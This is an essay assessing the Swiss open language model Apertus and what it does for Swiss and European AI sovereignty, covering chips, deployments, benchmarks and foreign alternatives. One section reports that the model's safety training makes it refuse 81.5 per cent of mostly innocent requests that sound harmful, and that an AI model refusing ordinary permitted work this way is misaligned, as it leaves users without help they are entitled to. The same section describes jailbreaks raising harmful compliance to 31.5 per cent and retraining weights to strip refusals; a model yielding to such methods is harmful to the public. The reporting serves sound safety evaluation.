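According to EPFL, the Canton of Ticino already uses Apertus for an in-house translation service, so it does not need to send sensitive government documents to a commercial provider. If a canton used a closed foreign service to translate a child-protection file from Italian into German, it would have to send the text to the supplier and rely on the supplier's contract and the laws of the supplier's country to protect it.

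With Apertus, the canton's IT office downloads the weights once and installs them on its own server, which then needs no internet connection. If the model gets legal terms wrong, the office can train it further on the canton's old translations, which also stay in the building. If EPFL and ETH abandoned the project, the service would keep running. The model would slowly become outdated, but the canton could pay a company to train it on new material.

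None of this requires a fully open model, since the file would also stay in the building with a foreign open-weight model. With Apertus, a citizen or a court can find out what the model was trained on, though a translation office may seldom need that information.

Training records are particularly useful to hospitals. Researchers at EPFL have built Meditron FO, a set of tools that turns any open language model into a medical one, and they publish the data and methods as well as the weights. The project's leader, Xavier Theimer-Lienhard, says in Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026) that we would never trust a doctor whose training nobody could verify, and that AI in healthcare should meet the same standard.

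The demand is fair, but models also need to be tested, as doctors are, because good records do not make a model's answers right. When EPFL and its partners put short factual questions to the general version 1.5, the smaller model answered 72 per cent of them falsely and the larger 60 per cent. Meditron FO also works with OLMo, an American model. Openness matters more than country of origin to a hospital that wants to inspect a model's training.

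### What openness cannot control

The freedom that protects a canton also extends to everyone else. A foreign company can download Apertus, improve it and sell the result as a closed service, even to Swiss customers, without paying or publishing anything. This does not reduce Swiss sovereignty, because other people's copies do not affect Switzerland's own. Jaggi hopes that openness will encourage innovation in Switzerland, across Europe and in multinational collaborations. But openness gives Switzerland no bargaining power, because it could not withhold Apertus in retaliation if the United States cut off the supply of chips.

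The developers also cannot control misuse. The operator of a closed service can block a user who asks for help with a crime, but anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it until it no longer refuses. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is one reason they filtered the data before training. They leave whoever runs the model responsible for defending it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

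For version 1.5, EPFL and its partners made copies with the refusals removed and tested how these could help someone plan an attack, for example with chemical or biological weapons. They also gave outside evaluators access to the copies, and say that a single serious risk could have stopped the release. Even though the project is fully open, they do not publish the detailed criteria, because these could help an attacker.

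The released model is only moderately hard to misuse. In a standard test, the smaller version 1.5 model complied with 1.3 per cent of plainly harmful requests, but with 31.5 per cent when they came with jailbreaks written by people. The developers say the chief defence against malicious use is "capability limitations, rather than alignment". They mean that they rely mainly on Apertus not being capable enough to be very dangerous, rather than on the training that makes a model follow its makers' rules. This is a reasonable argument for the present model, but it weakens with every improvement, and the team has promised steadily more capable versions.

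The safety training hinders honest users. On a set of difficult requests that sound harmful but are mostly innocent, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 per cent before the final stages of training to 81.5 per cent after them. A canton translating a child-protection file could well meet such a refusal. The team also publishes the earlier checkpoint, which both the canton and criminals could use instead.

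## Does Apertus make Switzerland and Europe less dependent?

No foreign company can take Apertus away from people who have downloaded it. But the model also needs chips to run on, developers who build something useful with it, and users who prefer it to ChatGPT. Switzerland's independence varies across these layers and is weakest in chips.

### From chips to people

Switzerland buys its AI chips abroad and will continue to do so. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, 90 per cent of the world's AI models, including Apertus, use Nvidia chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration shortened the list of countries that could freely import the most advanced chips, which was a setback for Swiss research. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, and Switzerland had no say in either decision.

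CSCS, the Swiss computing centre, decides who gets time on Alps, but the machine has no spare capacity. The centre's director, Thomas Schulthess, says in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that demand for a new supercomputer normally grows until the middle of its life. Alps was full almost from the first day because of the AI boom, and the pretraining of Apertus in particular. Alexander Ilic of the ETH AI Center told Swissinfo that Switzerland would probably need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years. Unless another supplier catches up with Nvidia, expanding Swiss computing power will mean ordering more from the same American company.

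According to Netzwoche's summary, Schulthess thinks one can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. Alps is a good example, because Switzerland chooses what runs on it but could not build another one alone. Switzerland therefore has to secure its sovereignty over computing again each time it buys a new system.

Switzerland has gained the most independence at the model layer. Antoine Bosselut, one of the project's leaders, warns in Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut off Switzerland overnight. This became more plausible in the first half of 2026, when American export controls restricted foreign nationals' access to the most advanced US models, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the programme of a conference organised by EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT).

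Some applications that use Apertus still rely on foreign technology. The Zurich digital agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions from the city's official web pages. The main version uses a model from OpenAI. A second version uses Apertus, but relies on a small open model from Alibaba to find the relevant pages. The non-profit Public AI, one of the services that host Apertus for the public, lists Amazon Web Services and Intel among its partners, so people in Switzerland can end up using Apertus on an American company's computers.

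Switzerland's main strength in AI is its people. It has 110.5 AI researchers and developers per 100,000 inhabitants, the highest rate in the world according to C4DT. In his May slides *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Marcel Salathé (2026), co-director of EPFL's AI Center, scored several countries out of 100 on what they need for AI. Switzerland got 100 for talent and 70 for turning AI into products, but only 55 for energy and 50 each for computing power and data. The United States got 90 for talent and 100 for everything else. Salathé gives no method for these scores, so they are best read as an expert's impressions.

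### How good is Apertus?

In the same slides, Salathé called Apertus the best fully open academic model in the world but said it could not match commercial models. He explained that companies can spend far more on training and use data that the Swiss team excludes for legal reasons. He said this two months before the release of version 1.5.

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds applications with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. The larger model was also well behind open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Codesota's *Apertus-70B-Instruct* lists scores of 77.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 47 per cent on MBPP+, a set of short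 programming tasks.

For version 1.5, the team trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion. On the project's website, EPFL and its partners call Apertus competitive with top open models of the same size. In their technical report of October 2026, however, they write that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". The report is more credible, since developers have no reason to understate their own work.

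Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* gives the most detailed comparison with named commercial models. Liip's software scored answers to real users' questions on ZüriCityGPT on a scale from 1 to 6, counting scores above 2 as acceptable and above 3 as good. Faithfulness, scored from 0 to 1, measures how closely an answer sticks to the source documents.

| | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
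|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scored | 1,466 | 287 | 3,935 | 216 |
| Acceptable | 91.5% | 87.1% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Good | 40.2% | 59.2% | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Faithfulness | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Apertus improved a great deal, but so did its competitor, and the gap in the share of good answers shrank only from 30 percentage points to 27. Both OpenAI models are cheap and built for high volume. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024, so on this task Apertus 1.5 still did worse than a model two years older.

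The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apertus, because its version of the chatbot received half as much source text with each question and used a different search component. When someone asked who the mayor of Zurich was, the search failed to find the name, and Apertus 1.5 replied that the documents did not contain it. Version 1.0 had named the previous mayor. Version 1.5's greater caution helps to explain why the share of acceptable answers fell.

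Liip also put the same 20 questions to both systems on one day. Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70 and GPT-5.6 Luna 5.15, and they tied on 12 questions. Liip concluded that the answers are equally good on most questions, which fits the 12 ties, but 20 questions is a very small sample. Luna failed only on *Wer bist du?* ("Who are you?"), and without that question its lead would grow from 0.45 to 0.74.

Liip pays about four times as much per token for Apertus as for Luna, so it gives Apertus less text to work with. At these prices, a Swiss authority that chose Apertus for sovereignty would pay more and get somewhat worse answers.

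Apertus is furthest behind as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps with other software, such as comparing and booking flights. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Ibrahim that version 1.5 had made considerable progress but was not yet at the level of other open-weight models. The instructions in the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* show that the model can either reason at length before it answers or use other software, but not both at once. Salathé dates the start of the "age of agents" to December 2025, so this weakness is in the area where commercial AI is moving fastest.

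### Who uses it?

Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2026 and six million by late October, when Swissinfo reported that it had overtaken the French company Mistral. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person can download a model many times and never use it. Better evidence comes from Oleg Lavrovsky, who looks after the Apertus community and told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 adapted versions.

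In Ticino, the cantonal migration office benefits most from the translation service because it handles personal documents in many languages. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translating between the national languages. "We're not doing charity," Binaghi said. According to CSCS, the Basel news outlet Bajour runs the model on its own computers to prepare local political news and has built a tool for searching years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Journalists use the tool to look for contradictions between what politicians said and what they later did.

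Apertus's largest potential audience is the users of Proton, a Swiss company known for private email. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that Proton added version 1.5 as an option in its AI assistant, Lumo, in September 2026. This made the model available to tens of millions of people, though it doesn't show how many choose it. The partnership may matter more for the feedback it provides. Commercial developers learn from millions of conversations, and the Apertus team had nothing comparable until Lumo users could volunteer anonymous comments on the model's answers.

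The canton of Aargau uses Swisscom's AI platform, according to Swisscom's *Digital sovereignty instead of dependency*. The platform offers Apertus, but an authority can gain some independence by choosing a Swiss host, whichever model it uses.

Liip itself had not used Apertus in any client project by September, because it felt the model was not ready. The people closest to the project disagree about how much this matters. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads it, told CSCS that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Eamonn Maguire, Proton's director of AI, told Anchisi that having one's own AI isn't enough and that it must be competitive "so that people actually use it". On dependence, Maguire is right, because a model that goes unused leaves its owner as reliant on ChatGPT as before, except in an emergency.

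### Is sovereignty out of reach?

The critics below address the Swiss project or AI sovereignty in general, rather than Mesot. Salathé's criticism is the broadest. In his essay *AI Sovereignty*, he compares himself to the child in "The Emperor's New Clothes". He argues that a sovereign country would need computing power that no other state can restrict, large amounts of data, deep talent, its own energy and the freedom to make its own rules. In his view, only the United States and possibly China come close. Switzerland has the talent but none of the rest. It does not make chips, it imports energy, and EU rules that it has no part in writing shape its laws.

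Most of this is hard to dispute, but Salathé's standard for sovereignty is close to autonomy. He recommends that small countries aim for the more modest goal of "talent sovereignty", meaning enough skilled people to adapt the world's AI to local needs. He objects much more to the word "sovereignty" than to Apertus, which he names as the kind of targeted project that makes sense.

The Federal Chancellery has more practical doubts. It told Swissinfo that sovereign technology needs constant spending on staff as well as machines, and that open-source models such as Apertus offer no extra stability, since volunteers around the world maintain them. The Chancellery is right about spending, as the ETH Board's money for the initiative runs only to 2028. But its objection about volunteers does not fit Apertus, which three publicly funded institutions develop with their own researchers and engineers.

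### Scattered computers and departing graduates

Sabine Süsstrunk, president of the Swiss Science Council, which advises the government, argues in ICTjournal's *Sabine Süsstrunk, Conseil suisse de la science et EPFL* (October 2026) that Switzerland's AI infrastructure is too fragmented. Universities build their own systems, which wastes resources on duplicates when money is tight and computing is getting more expensive. She says a researcher in Geneva who outgrows the local machines should be able to move to Alps without rewriting everything.

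Her remedy is a tiered system, with very large machines such as Alps at the top and medium-sized ones below for the many researchers who use AI as a tool but do not build models. She also wants a simpler point of access, compatible software and specialists who can turn a historian's question into a computing task. Switzerland could do all of this without asking anyone abroad, so fragmentation is a reason to organise better rather than give up. Better organisation would not produce 20 times the computing power, though. Apertus also already takes up a large share of the public supply, and Lavrovsky admits that this allocation is, in Ibrahim's words, "not without debate".

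The loss of graduates is more awkward, because it affects the one layer where Switzerland leads. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich. They offer internships to ETH researchers and mentors to students, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), which draws on reporting by the newspaper NZZ. Google gave the ETH AI Center CHF 500,000 in 2026. Andreas Krause, who heads the center, says a large share of its graduates go to big technology companies, though nobody has exact figures. He considers this a problem for Swiss digital sovereignty.

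Many of these graduates still work in Zurich, where they pay taxes and can change jobs or start companies. Salathé expects Switzerland's talent score to slip only from 100 to 95, which would still be the highest of the countries he compares. Apertus also gives people who want to train large models a reason to stay, since few other Swiss employers offer that work. But an engineer at Google's Zurich office improves Google's models, and a university can't match the salary. A public project with a budget of a few million francs a year will at best slow this loss.

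### Why not host a stronger foreign model?

A canton can also use a foreign open-weight model without sending its files abroad. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Apertus started out about two years behind.

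The strongest objection to the case for Apertus is that Kimi and Ergo protect about as well against losing a supplier. A small country can build on models made elsewhere, as Singapore does. Its SEA-LION project adapts such models, including Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages.

Size is one practical obstacle. Mistral released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the graphics memory of 21 Alps chips. The larger Apertus needs two chips. CSCS could easily spare 21, but a canton's IT office would struggle to buy them. Compression reduces the memory needed, and Rachid Guerraoui of EPFL spoke at the November conference about running large open models locally without losing accuracy.

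Trust is another issue. Swissinfo notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek refuses to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A user can notice a refusal like that, but subtler slants are harder to find without the training data. This is why AI Singapore included Apertus in its project. Leslie Teo told Ibrahim that researchers sometimes need to know exactly which data went into a model. He also acknowledged that giving up data to keep a model open reduces its performance.

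The supply of open-weight models may not last, either. A downloaded copy of Kimi will remain usable, but the release of its successor depends on decisions in Beijing and Washington. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). A company can also stop publishing its weights. Switzerland would then benefit from having people who know how to train a model from scratch.

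That is an argument for maintaining the skill, and it does not require anyone to use Apertus where a foreign model works better. An engineer could also combine the two approaches by using the Swiss team's published Romansh training examples to teach the language to a stronger open-weight model.

### A step towards sovereignty

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, concludes that Switzerland "has not achieved full AI sovereignty" with Apertus but has taken a meaningful step towards it. The gains it lists are less dependence on foreign models, more control over particular uses and valuable local expertise. Ticino's migration office does have that control, and ETH and EPFL have the expertise. Evidence that Switzerland as a whole depends less on foreign models is weaker, because 70 known deployments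 are few compared with the everyday use of American chatbots.

Matthias Stürmer, who heads an institute for public-sector transformation at the Bern University of Applied Sciences, is more hopeful. Before Apertus came out, he and Plüss, in *Digitale Souveränität*, welcomed the plan to train open-source models on Alps because it would extend digital sovereignty to running AI. Two months after the release, Stürmer argued in *Switzerland must not give in to the Big Tech narrative*, an interview with Ibrahim (2025), that the country could be more independent of companies such as Microsoft. His call for the state to set an example, in kmu.admin.ch's *In IT, the state must lead by example* (2026), addresses the gap in the ITU's account, because public bodies that buy open software create the demand that a free model lacks. They would still have to accept the difference in quality.

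The conference of 10 November 2026 moved the discussion from ownership to the ability to switch. C4DT defined AI sovereignty as the capacity to decide how to build, buy and use AI, to change provider and to manage dependence on others. It called this "strategic autonomy, not independence", which does not require making everything at home. By this standard, Apertus is useful even to an organisation that uses Claude every day, provided the organisation could switch to Apertus in a reasonable time. The organisers also wanted to extend planning beyond the federal administration to companies, cantons and universities, and to learn from Canada, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They promised recommendations for a national strategy, but C4DT has since published only video of the four sessions, in *Recordings of AI Sovereignty Conference* (2026).

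### Would a European effort change the picture?

Several proposals start from the idea that Switzerland is too small to reduce its dependence alone. Joshua Tan and others want an "Airbus for AI", modelled on the aircraft maker that European states set up to compete with the American industry. Swissinfo reports that David Shrier and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London propose a federation of national AI systems that share data, computers and research. Sommer writes in *How Switzerland can move towards an independent digital future* that the Swiss association Digitale Gesellschaft also wants the country to work with the EU.

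Scale would help with both computing and models. Salathé thinks the EU, with its 450 million people, could in theory achieve the sovereignty he considers impossible for Switzerland, but he is disappointed by its lack of decisive action. He expects some improvement, and in his slides the computing power score of the EU and the UK rises from 45 to 55, while Switzerland's stays at 50. A shared European model could also spread the cost of training over many budgets and draw on more languages and feedback from more users.

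So far there is more cooperation in distributing models than in building them. Public AI offers EuroLLM, a European language model, alongside Apertus. Mistral, a private company, built Europe's most ambitious open-weight model, Large 4, and can decide for itself whether to publish the next one. Pooling money would not remove the dependence on Nvidia, but European countries buying chips together could negotiate from a stronger position than Switzerland can alone.
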